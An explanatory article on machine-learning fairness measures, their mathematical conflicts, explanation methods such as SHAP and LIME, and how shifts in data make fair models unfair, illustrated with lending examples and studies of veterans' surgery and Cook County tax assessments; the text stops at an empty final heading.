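# Limits of explainability and bias-detection tools for keeping machine learning fair as data change

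## Fairness measures, explanation methods and changing data

Fairness research in machine learning studies whether predictive models treat groups of people unequally and what can be done about it. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and courts to estimate who will be arrested again. The models learn from past records, which reflect the inequalities of their time. Law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race, sex or nationality, which are called protected attributes. Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs seldom helps much, because other inputs, known as proxies, contain the same information.

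Bias-detection tools compare a model's results across groups. Explanation methods give reasons for its outputs, for example by showing how much each fact about an applicant affected the output. Both usually examine one model on one dataset, while a model in use processes data about new people in a changing economy. Whether these tools can keep a model fair once its data change depends on what "fair" means, what an explanation contains, and how the data have changed.

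### Measuring fairness between groups

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model has judged 2,000 applicants, half from group a and half from group b. We also know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender can know. Sorting the applicants by prediction and true outcome gives a confusion matrix for each group, and we can calculate the usual fairness measures from these matrices.

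| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 150 | 100 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 50 | 100 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 200 | 400 |
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 75% | 50% |
| Selection rate (share approved) | 65% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
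| Precision (share of approved who repay) | 92.3% | 80% |

Here Ŷ = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, and G is the group. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in the chosen measure.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The lender misses statistical parity by 15 percentage points. The measure needs no information about outcomes, and Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, links this convenience to its place in many legal and professional frameworks. A company can also satisfy the measure while choosing poorly within one group. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The second group's recruits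 then perform worse, so the company's carelessness gives that group a bad track record.

Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The lender meets this exactly. Equal opportunity is weaker because it covers only y = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Error-rate balance is another name for equalized odds, since the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. The case for equalized odds is that it shows who is harmed by mistakes. The main worry is that it treats the recorded outcome as a measure of merit, and the record may itself reflect injustice.

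Predictive parity means equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Here the gap is 12.3 points. An approval in group a is a safer bet than an approval in group b.

Calibration concerns models that output a risk or probability R instead of a yes or no. Within each group, of the people who receive the score r, a share r should turn out positive:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and each group g

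If the lender gave every approved applicant the same probability of repayment, the right figure would be 87%, since 1,000 of the 1,150 repay. That figure is calibrated for approved applicants as a whole, but it is too low for group a and too high for group b. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces approximate calibration by group, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs. Requiring calibration by group as a fairness rule may therefore change very little.

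Much of the literature uses more general names for these ideas. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives the names as independence for demographic parity, separation for the conditions on error rates, and sufficiency for predictive parity and calibration by group.

### Which measures conflict

The lender's model has equal error rates and unequal precision. This is arithmetic, and no amount of care in building the model would remove it. Let p be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

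precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If two groups share both error rates but differ in p, their precision must differ too. Error-rate balance and predictive parity therefore cannot both hold when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect. This impossibility result applies when the model approves at least some people who would default and at least some who would repay. A lender that never approved a defaulter would have 100% precision in both groups, however many good applicants it turned away.

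Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the same relation the other way round, with FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the lender also wants 92.3% precision in group b, while still approving 80% of the applicants in that group who would repay. The formula gives a false positive rate of 6.7%, compared with 20% in group a. The lender could instead let precision in group a fall to 80%, which would mean approving 60% of that group's defaulters if the true positive rate stayed the same. Either option makes precision equal across the groups but leaves their false positive rates different.

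Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the score satisfied predictive parity. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, the score could satisfy predictive parity only with some imbalance in its error rates, so both findings could be true.

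*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores. It considers calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among people with a positive outcome and the same average score among people with a negative one. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software because it does not depend on how the scores are computed.

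Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. If error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, which for the lender is 0.6 × 25 = 15 percentage points. This gap is zero only if base rates are equal or if the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, which would make it useless. *Classification* gives a real example, using US Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on the credit scores of about 174,000 people. Thresholds that equalized acceptance rates across racial groups gave the black group more than three times the false positive rate of the Asian group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are compatible when base rates differ.

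A model can improve on one fairness measure without getting worse on another. Suppose the lender's model had started out worse in group b, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. Its precision there would have been 70%. If better data then brought the model to the figures in the table, the error-rate gaps would close, the precision gap would shrink from 22.3 points to 12.3, and the selection gap would stay the same. The theorems rule out exact equality on several measures at once, but a bad model can still improve on all of them.

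Practitioners rarely insist on exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates and precision that remain possible when groups may differ slightly on each. On their grid, the number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained possible as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points. They also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three conditions without losing precision. For loan default in Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, such a selection existed at every size they tried. For a German-language exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones, no such selection existed. However, the search used the true outcomes, so a model that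 has only the inputs might never produce such a selection even where one exists.

Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) analyses people who adjust their behaviour to how a classifier rewards it. If their responses make the groups' base rates equal, equal error rates and predictive parity become compatible. But when compliance is systematically harder for one group, the two are compatible only if the stakes of classification differ between the groups, which many would consider unfair in itself.

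### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. In words: reveal the applicant's inputs to the model one at a time, record how much the expected output moves when input i arrives, and average over every order of arrival. In symbols, with M inputs,

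φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over all sets of inputs without i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Suppose the average predicted chance of repayment is 70%. Knowing an applicant's income raises it to 80%, knowing only their debts lowers it to 65%, and knowing both gives 78%. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 13 if it comes second, so its share is 11.5. Debts get −3.5. The shares add up to the 8 points between the average and this applicant's prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

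SHAP values can change when the data change, because they are measured against an expected prediction, which is an average over some population. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value is the input's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If a credit score gives 2 points per £1,000 of income, an applicant on £30,000 gets a SHAP value for income of +10 when the average income is £25,000 and −4 when the average is £32,000, even though the model and the applicant's income are the same.

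LIME explains a prediction by approximating the model near that case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple model (usually linear, with few inputs) to the results. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the case, π sets what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. A good fit near one applicant does not guarantee a good fit near another. Still, LIME can expose a model that will perform badly on different data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such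 as "Posting", which came from the message headers.

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a model to give a different result, ideally through the smallest change that would do so. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns something they can act on, and nobody has to understand the model's internals. But the advice applies to the current model, and if the applicant takes two years to reach £45,000, the bank may well be using a different one by then.

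The last approach is to replace separate explanations with a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short list of rules. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) calls these "glassbox" models and provides one, the explainable boosting machine. Its prediction is a sum of one contribution per feature, so the explanation of a single case is exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out.

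Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that only inherently interpretable models should be used in high-stakes settings. An after-the-fact explanation cannot be wholly faithful to the original model, Rudin argues, because if it were, it would be the same model and the original would be unnecessary. The explanation may even use different inputs. For example, if a score predicts arrest from age and criminal history, an approximation could reproduce most of its outputs using race, and so "explain" a prediction by a fact the score never used. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate on structured data, and cites a three-rule model that uses age and past crimes and predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS. We find the argument about faithfulness persuasive, but it only addresses whether people can see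 what a model does, and a model they fully understand can still be unfair.

### Kinds of change in the data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it later processes. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Let X stand for the inputs other than group membership.

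In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X, G) stays the same. For example, an advertising campaign may bring the lender many more young applicants with short credit histories, but applicants with any given history repay as often as before.

In base-rate shift, also known as label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y, G) stays the same. For example, fewer people repay loans in a recession, but the features of repayers and defaulters in each group are distributed as before. The model's error rates within each group therefore stay the same. If repayment in group b falls from 50% to 25%, equalized odds is unaffected, but precision in that group drops from 80% to 57%.

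Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X, G). For example, a rise in interest rates can make repayments too high for an income that used to cover them, so applicants with the same details become less likely to repay.

Finally, the group proportions P(G) can change, which Barrainkua and colleagues call demographic shift. If the lender opens branches in a region where group b makes up 80% of applicants, precision over all applicants falls from 87% to 83%, even with no change inside either group.

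Most real shifts are mixtures of these. Fairness drift is a change over time in a deployed model's fairness gap. Which fairness measure drifts depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Revealing unfairness and removing it

Writing about explanation methods often conflates finding a fairness gap with closing it. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and separated "epistemic" goals, which concern what people can observe about a model's fairness, from "substantial" goals, which concern altering it. Detecting unfairness and analysing its sources are epistemic goals, while mitigation, meaning a change to the data, training or outputs that is intended to reduce a gap, is a substantial one.

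The table of loans shows that precision differs between the groups, but not why. A prejudiced loan officer and an unequal labour market could produce identical figures. Explanations may reveal unequal treatment that outcome measures miss. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two hypothetical applicants who are alike except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. Comparing approvals would not reveal this difference.

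To remove bias once it has been found, somebody has to choose which measure to equalize and accept what happens to the others. The repair also has to last. Suppose the lender cuts the false positive rate in group b to 6.7%, so that precision is 92.3% in both groups. If the recession then lowers repayment in group b to 25% but spares group a, precision in group b drops to 80%. The original 12.3-point gap returns, even though the repair is still in place.

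## How a fair model becomes unfair when its data change

A fairness gap can appear even if the model doesn't change. Each fairness measure is a rate within a particular set of people, such as everyone in group b who would repay a loan, and a shift in the data can change who is in that set.

### Base-rate shift

A base-rate shift leaves each group's TPR and FPR fixed, so equalized odds continues to hold if it held before. The selection rate changes with the base rate p, because it is an average of TPR and FPR weighted by how common each outcome is:

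selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each of two groups, and both groups have a base rate of 0.3. It selects 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 of each group with a precision of 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63, so it satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. If one group's base rate then rises to 0.5 while its TPR and FPR stay the same, its selection rate becomes 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 and its precision becomes 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The model still satisfies equalized odds, but the groups now differ by 12 points in selection rate and 17 points in precision.

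Each one-point change in the base rate changes the selection rate by TPR − FPR points, which is 0.6 here. The selection rate therefore drifts more for a model that separates the two outcomes well than for one that separates them poorly. It does not drift at all when TPR equals FPR, because the model then cannot tell the outcomes apart.

Precision is easier to follow in odds:

odds that a selected person is positive = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

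In the example, TPR / FPR is 4. The odds of a positive outcome in the group rise from 3:7 to 1:1, so the odds for a selected person rise from 12:7 to 4:1. If predictive parity held before the shift, it holds afterwards only if the odds of the outcome changed by the same factor in both groups. Calibration also worsens, because the odds at every score rise by a factor of 7/3. People in this group with a predicted risk of 30% now have an actual risk of 50%.

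Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result for base rates that change by different amounts in different groups. Equalized odds always carries over to the new data, as do equal opportunity and the balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues. Demographic parity can hold both before and after the shift only if the model is uninformative or if the changes match exactly:

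change in pₐ × (TPRₐ − FPRₐ) = change in p_b × (TPR_b − FPR_b)

For the model above, this means both base rates must move by the same number of points. If a disease becomes more common in only one population, a useful model that satisfied demographic parity will then violate it.

In Asiaee and Aryan's experiments on simulated data, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 3 points however far the base rates moved, while the selection gap grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Setting new thresholds for each group could reduce the selection gap, but in one simulation, cutting it from 10.6 points to 2.0 raised the equalized-odds gap from 2.9 points to about 15. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they cannot show how often real data shift in this way, because the researchers constructed each dataset so that the inputs typical of each outcome stayed the same.

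That assumption is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. If more people catch the disease, the new patients will probably have much the same symptoms as earlier ones. It is less plausible for loans, where the inputs describe a person's finances before anyone knows the outcome.

### Concept shift and covariate shift

Suppose a recession cuts the repayment rate among the previous section's 1,000 group b applicants from 50% to 25%. If only this base rate changed, the false positive rate would stay at 20%, but the selection rate would fall from 50% to 35% and precision from 80% to 57%.

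The recession could instead cause half of the would-be repayers to lose their jobs after they apply. Their applications look the same as those of other repayers, so the lender approves 80% of them. The lender now approves 300 of the group's 750 defaulters, so the false positive rate doubles to 40% and precision falls to 40%. The selection rate stays at 50% because the applications are the same as before. This is a concept shift. It preserves demographic parity but breaks equalized odds, whereas a base-rate shift does the reverse. Repayment falls by the same amount in both cases, so the lender can't tell from the base rate alone which measures are at risk.

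Covariate shift within one group can change all the measures at once. Suppose a different lender classifies applicants as strong, middling or weak, with repayment rates of 90%, 60% and 20% respectively, and approves everyone except the weak. Each group starts with 400 strong, 200 middling and 400 weak applicants. An advertising campaign then brings in many young people from group b, changing that group's applicants to 200 strong, 500 middling and 300 weak.

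| | Both groups before | Group b after |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 86% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 48% |
| Precision | 80% | 69% |

A middling applicant is just as likely to repay as before, and the lender still approves them. The false positive rate rises because middling applicants now make up a larger share of group b's defaulters. The risk estimates of 90%, 60% and 20% remain correct, so calibration by group holds.

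*Is it Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the amount of covariate shift predicts the amount of unfairness, using four ordinary models and seven fairness algorithms on five datasets from education, finance, employment and criminal justice. The study measured how far each group's inputs had moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and calculated ten fairness measures. In several cases, models trained to be fair became much less fair on the shifted data, but neither the size nor the direction of the shift correlated with the size or direction of the unfairness.

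The lending example suggests that this happens partly because a general measure of distance treats all changes in the inputs alike, while a fairness gap depends on where in the range of inputs they happen. Turning 100 weak applicants into middling ones changes who gets a loan, but turning 100 strong applicants into middling ones changes only how many loans are not repaid. Concept shift may be another reason. Deho and colleagues assumed, for lack of data, that the relation between inputs and outcomes had stayed the same. If it changed, some of the unfairness came from a shift that their measure could not detect.

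### Changed group proportions

A change in group b's share of applicants does not by itself alter the gaps between the groups, but a change in the mix of some other characteristic within a group can. Suppose a lender approves 90% of the older women who would repay and 60% of the younger ones, and two thirds of the women who would repay are older. The true positive rate for women is then 80%, the same as for men. If two thirds are younger instead, the rate for women drops to 70%, 10 points below the rate for men.

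Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, point out that algorithms designed to limit unfair behaviour typically assume that the training data represent the population the model will serve. They developed algorithms whose guarantees still hold when subgroups become more or less common, as long as the data within each subgroup do not change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training a model to be stable under any mix of groups, so that nobody has to know the future mix. Guarantees about the mix are useful when a company enters a new region, but they do not protect against changes within a group, such as when a recession affects its members' finances.

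The table shows how each type of change affects the rates of the group in which it occurs when the model and everything else stay the same.

| Change | Selection rate | Error rates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | Moves | Fixed | Moves |
| Concept shift, same inputs | Fixed | Can move | Can move |
| Covariate shift | Can move | Can move | Can move |
| Group's share of the population | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

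### Bounds on how unfair a model can become

An organisation may not know exactly how its data will change, but it may be willing to assume a limit on how much they will change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, start from such a limit for each group and calculate the largest fairness gap that could result. Their method makes no assumption about why the data change.

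For base-rate shift with two groups, the bound on the selection gap is

new gap ≤ old gap + sum over groups of |change in p| × |TPR − FPR|

In the first example, one base rate rose by 20 points and TPR − FPR was 0.6, so the bound allowed an increase of 12 points, which was the actual increase. If both base rates had risen by 20 points, the bound would have allowed a gap of 24 points, even though the real gap would have been zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound ignores the direction of each change and so exaggerates the danger when the groups move together.

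For covariate shift the bound is

new gap ≤ old gap + sum over groups of √( s × (1 − s) × Var(w) )

Here s is the group's original selection rate, and w is each kind of input's share of the new data divided by its share of the old data. The term s × (1 − s) is largest when s is one half, so the bound is loosest for a model that selects about half of a group. In the advertising example, strong applicants became half as common in group b, middling ones 2.5 times as common and weak ones 0.75 times as common. The variance of w is 0.575, and the bound allows a selection gap of up to 37 points, compared with an actual gap of 10 points.

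Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and comparing women with men. They tested some models on data from the same state four years later. The base rate had shifted more than the inputs, and the base-rate bound overestimated the change in the selection gap but had the right order of magnitude. They tested other models on data from a different state, a change similar to using a medical imaging model at a new hospital. The inputs had shifted more than the base rate, and the covariate bound on the selection gap was useful only for some thresholds.

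The assumptions behind the bounds are a larger problem. Each formula covers one type of shift, and Chen and colleagues note that the formulas cannot simply be combined for the mixed shifts that are usual in practice. Someone also has to choose the limit on the shift before it happens, and a hospital that chose one in 2019 would probably not have allowed for the pandemic. We would use the bounds to compare models, or to reject one that a small shift could make very unfair, but not as a guarantee that a model will stay fair.

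### Ten years of predictions for US veterans

The most detailed evidence on real fairness drift comes from surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 surgical cases at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used cases from 2013 to train random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a patient's risks of death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked the models on each quarter's cases from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with white patients and women with men. The models did not use race as an input. Davis and colleagues applied the models to past records, so the study does not address how decisions based on a model's predictions can alter later data.

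The study tracked accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, and the integrated calibration index, which measures how far predicted risks are from observed frequencies. At the start, accuracy was between 9 and 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. But the share of readmissions that the readmission model caught was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model caught was 18 points lower. The study mainly examined how such gaps changed afterwards.

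Davis and colleagues tracked each original model alongside an updated version. A program monitored calibration across all patients and raised an alarm when it worsened. A second procedure then used recent cases to select the mildest correction that would help. The options ranged from raising or lowering every predicted risk to a more flexible adjustment of the whole scale. This approach resembles current practice, in which hospitals maintain one model for all patients.

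The program recalibrated the mortality model twice, in 2014 and 2018. In the original model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened over the ten years. Updating slowed the widening but did not bring the gap back to its starting level. The calibration gap between the sexes narrowed in the original model, and the calibration gap by race showed no trend with or without updates.

The readmission model deteriorated most and needed six recalibrations: two in 2014, one each in 2017 and 2018, and two in 2020. Its performance changed in similar ways for Black and white patients, so the gaps by race stayed broadly stable with or without updates. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in the original model, and updating returned it to about its original size. But updating improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the calibration gap tended to be larger than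 without updates, although this trend was not statistically significant. The updated model was as accurate overall as the original had been in 2013, but it caught a smaller share of readmissions.

The program recalibrated the pneumonia model in 2014, in 2016 and twice in 2020. Accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell further for Black patients, which widened the gap between the two groups. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

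The pneumonia results by sex depend on the measure. In the original model, the accuracy gap between women and men grew while the calibration gap shrank. The calibration gap shrank only because calibration got worse for men while staying stable for women. Updating the model restored most of the calibration lost for men, but in later years the updated model had a larger calibration gap than the original, so anyone comparing the two by that gap alone would have preferred the original. Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating relieved some of the drift in the accuracy gap, but they found no significant effect in their statistical test (P = 0.73 to 0.75).

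Updating the model probably favoured men because the data contain about ten times as many cases involving men (1,580,989) as women (158,677). A correction fitted to all patients therefore mostly fits men.

Pneumonia followed only about 2% of operations, so the accuracy of the pneumonia model depends almost entirely on how it classifies patients who do not get pneumonia. The share of them that it classifies correctly is one minus the false positive rate. A pure base-rate shift would leave this share unchanged, but it fell, and it fell faster for Black patients. The recorded characteristics of patients without pneumonia must therefore have changed as well, either because different people were having surgery or because hospitals recorded their details differently.

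Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory and discuss its limitations. They did not correct for testing many trends, although they used a stricter significance threshold (0.01) than usual. Estimates for women were imprecise, and there were too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and white. We would not rely on the exact pattern for any one outcome. The finding that updates sometimes narrow a gap, sometimes leave it unchanged and sometimes widen it is more reliable, because it appears across several models and measures.

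### Evidence from outside medicine

There is less evidence from other fields, and some of it is weak. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that a credit model's racial gap in selection rates ranged from about 1 to 3 points across test years, and its gap in true positive rates from about 1 to 8. The changes were largest in 2020 and 2021, but the recession in those years was simulated, so the result is limited evidence about real borrowers.

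*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang et al., 2025) examines how adding progressively older training data affects the fairness of models that predict which students will stay enrolled. It uses 12 years of records from 23 US community colleges and measures fairness by the largest difference between groups in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Fairness worsened when marginalised groups' data had shifted differently from their peers' data. In simulations, predictions became more biased when the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed more for some groups than for others.

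Yao and colleagues also found in their simulations that covariate shift alone had no significant effect on performance, as measured by AUC. This is consistent with the lending example, where covariate shift opened a false positive gap of 21 points, because AUC measures how well a model ranks people and ignores the threshold at which it approves them. The study is only indirect evidence of fairness drift, since it varied the training data instead of following one model in use. But it suggests that retraining on all available data can teach a model relationships that no longer hold for some groups.

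The closest replication concerns property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. An assessor there estimates each home's value every three years, and the owner's tax depends on that estimate. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price varies with the price of the home. A slope of zero is fair, and a negative slope means owners of cheaper homes pay too much relative to owners of expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017. At that slope, a home that costs twice as much as another has a ratio about 27% lower.

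House prices then nearly doubled in the least expensive fifth of southern neighbourhoods between 2017 and 2022, while rising by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The slope moved to −0.38 while the 2017 assessments were still in force, so the assessments became fairer without anyone changing them. They came from an older system of linear regressions and manual adjustments, but the same thing can happen with any model whose outputs stay in force while prices move.

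The county later introduced a machine learning model with richer data, first in Chicago (2021), then in the northern suburbs (2022) and the south (2023). Liu compared each area with those that had not yet switched. In Chicago, the reform roughly halved the slope from −0.43, although the evidence is only moderate (P = 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification). In the north, where assessments had already been fairly accurate, the slope hardly changed. In the south, the estimated effect on the slope was −0.01 (standard error 0.03).

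The southern result arose partly because rising prices had already corrected some of the unfairness. The boom also stalled in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. The new model had learned from sales during the boom, so it set values there too high. In Chicago, prices in the fastest-growing neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model set values too low. Liu attributes these opposite errors to what the market did after training, and concludes that a study of a single deployment cannot separate the quality of an algorithm from the state of the market.

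## What feature attributions show about bias

Low feature importance for a protected attribute such as sex or race does not show that a model treats groups fairly. Feature attributions describe how a model responds to its inputs, but a fairness gap also depends on how those inputs differ between groups. Developers often use attributions to check for bias and conclude that a model is fair if the protected attribute has little importance. Deck and colleagues found published articles that take low importance as a guarantee of demographic parity.

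### Zero importance and a 50-point gap

Suppose a lender records each applicant's group and a postcode feature z, which is 1 for people in certain districts and 0 for everyone else. The model approves exactly the applicants with z = 1. Groups A and B are equally large, and 80% of group A but 30% of group B live in those districts. Some years later, more members of group B have moved in, and 60% of the group now live there.

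| | Original applicants | Later applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate, group B | 30% | 60% |
| Gap in approval rates | 50 points | 20 points |
| SHAP value for group | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value for z, approved applicant | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value for z, refused applicant | −0.55 | −0.70 |

Changing an applicant's group never changes the model's output, so SHAP in its usual form gives group a value of zero and attributes each decision entirely to postcode. At first, 55% of applicants get a loan, so an approved applicant's SHAP value for postcode (z) is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. When the overall approval rate rises to 70%, that value falls to 0.30, even though the model is the same.

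The value for z does not reveal the gap either. If p_A and p_B are the shares of the two groups with z = 1, then

gap in approval rates = p_A − p_B

SHAP value for z, approved applicant = 1 − (p_A + p_B) / 2

The gap depends on the difference between the shares of each group living in the favoured districts, while the SHAP value depends on the average of those shares. If 55% of each group lived there, the SHAP value would still be 0.45, but there would be no gap.

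A protected attribute can also be important in a model that satisfies demographic parity. The lender could close the original gap by approving five in seven group B applicants from other districts, raising the group's approval rate from 30% to 80%. Group membership would then affect the output, so its attribution would no longer be zero. Deck and colleagues therefore describe low importance as neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness.

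These attributions also don't use any information about repayment, so they would be identical in the following two cases. If the people with z = 1 were exactly those who would repay, the model would make no mistakes and would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. If postcode were instead unrelated to repayment within each group, the true positive rates would be 80% for one group and 30% for the other.

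### The choice of reference data

To calculate what a model would do without an input, SHAP replaces that input with other values, usually from a reference dataset. The 0.45 in the example comes from comparing an approved applicant with all applicants. The same applicant's value for z is 0.20 when compared with group A alone, 0.70 when compared with group B alone, and zero when compared with other approved applicants. An attribution therefore means little unless the reader knows the reference data.

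The value for z fell to 0.30 only because the lender recalculated it using the later applicants. If the lender had kept the original reference data, an approved applicant's value would have stayed at 0.45 even as the gap shrank by 30 points. This matters to anyone who wants to use attributions to detect drift.

In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare three ways of filling in missing inputs. The simplest uses one fixed baseline, such as zero for every input. They use a linear model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs to show how arbitrary this can be. Being male gets an attribution of zero if the developer codes men as 0, but −10 if the developer codes men as 1 and adjusts the model to keep its predictions the same.

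The second way, which gives the usual form of SHAP, draws missing values from the reference data regardless of the known inputs. The third, called conditional, draws them only from people who share the known inputs. The choice makes a large difference in the postcode example. Knowing only that an applicant belongs to group A raises the expected approval rate from 55% to 80%, but once the postcode is known, group adds nothing. Averaging these two effects, 25 points and zero, gives 12.5 points, so each member of group A gets a conditional attribution of +0.125 for group, and each member of group B gets −0.125. After the shift, the values are +0.05 and −0.05.

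Here the attribution for group does shrink along with the gap, but the method credits an input the model never uses. An auditor who saw 0.125 could not tell whether the model relied a little on group itself or a lot on something correlated with it. Chen and colleagues add that conditional attributions are hard to estimate because few people in a dataset share any long list of characteristics.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, using the same models and calculation method so that only the treatment of missing inputs varied. The versions fell into groups, and those within a group ranked the inputs similarly. A baseline of zeros did best on a test that removes inputs in order of importance, but its rankings differed from those of the versions that sample real data. No version was best on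 every measure. Two analysts could therefore use the same model and software package, choose different settings, and disagree about which inputs matter most.

### When an explanation omits the protected attribute

Some explanations apply to only one group even though they don't include group membership. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, study explanations that list a minimal set of facts about a person sufficient to guarantee the decision. In their example, based on a German credit dataset, a model classifies a male applicant as a good risk. The explanation lists his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his wish to buy a car and his being single. Gender is not on the list, but the dataset contains no single women who want a car loan, so the explanation can apply only to men.

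A standard test for bias is to change the protected attribute and see whether the decision changes. Sonna and Grastien prove that where a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real person although only one of them fails this test. For example, one rule might approve single people who want a car, and another only single men who want a car. The two rules approve the same applicants in this dataset because every single applicant who wants a car is a man. A bank that replaced the second rule with the first would pass the test without changing any of these decisions.

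The two rules give different results as soon as one woman applies for a car loan. Whether an input is a proxy therefore depends on the applicants as well as the model, and can change when the applicants change. But Sonna and Grastien's definition requires a proxy to reveal the protected attribute with certainty in some context, so it would not cover the postcode example, where both groups live in both kinds of district. Most proxies in real data probably don't reveal the attribute with certainty either.

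### Attributing the gap itself

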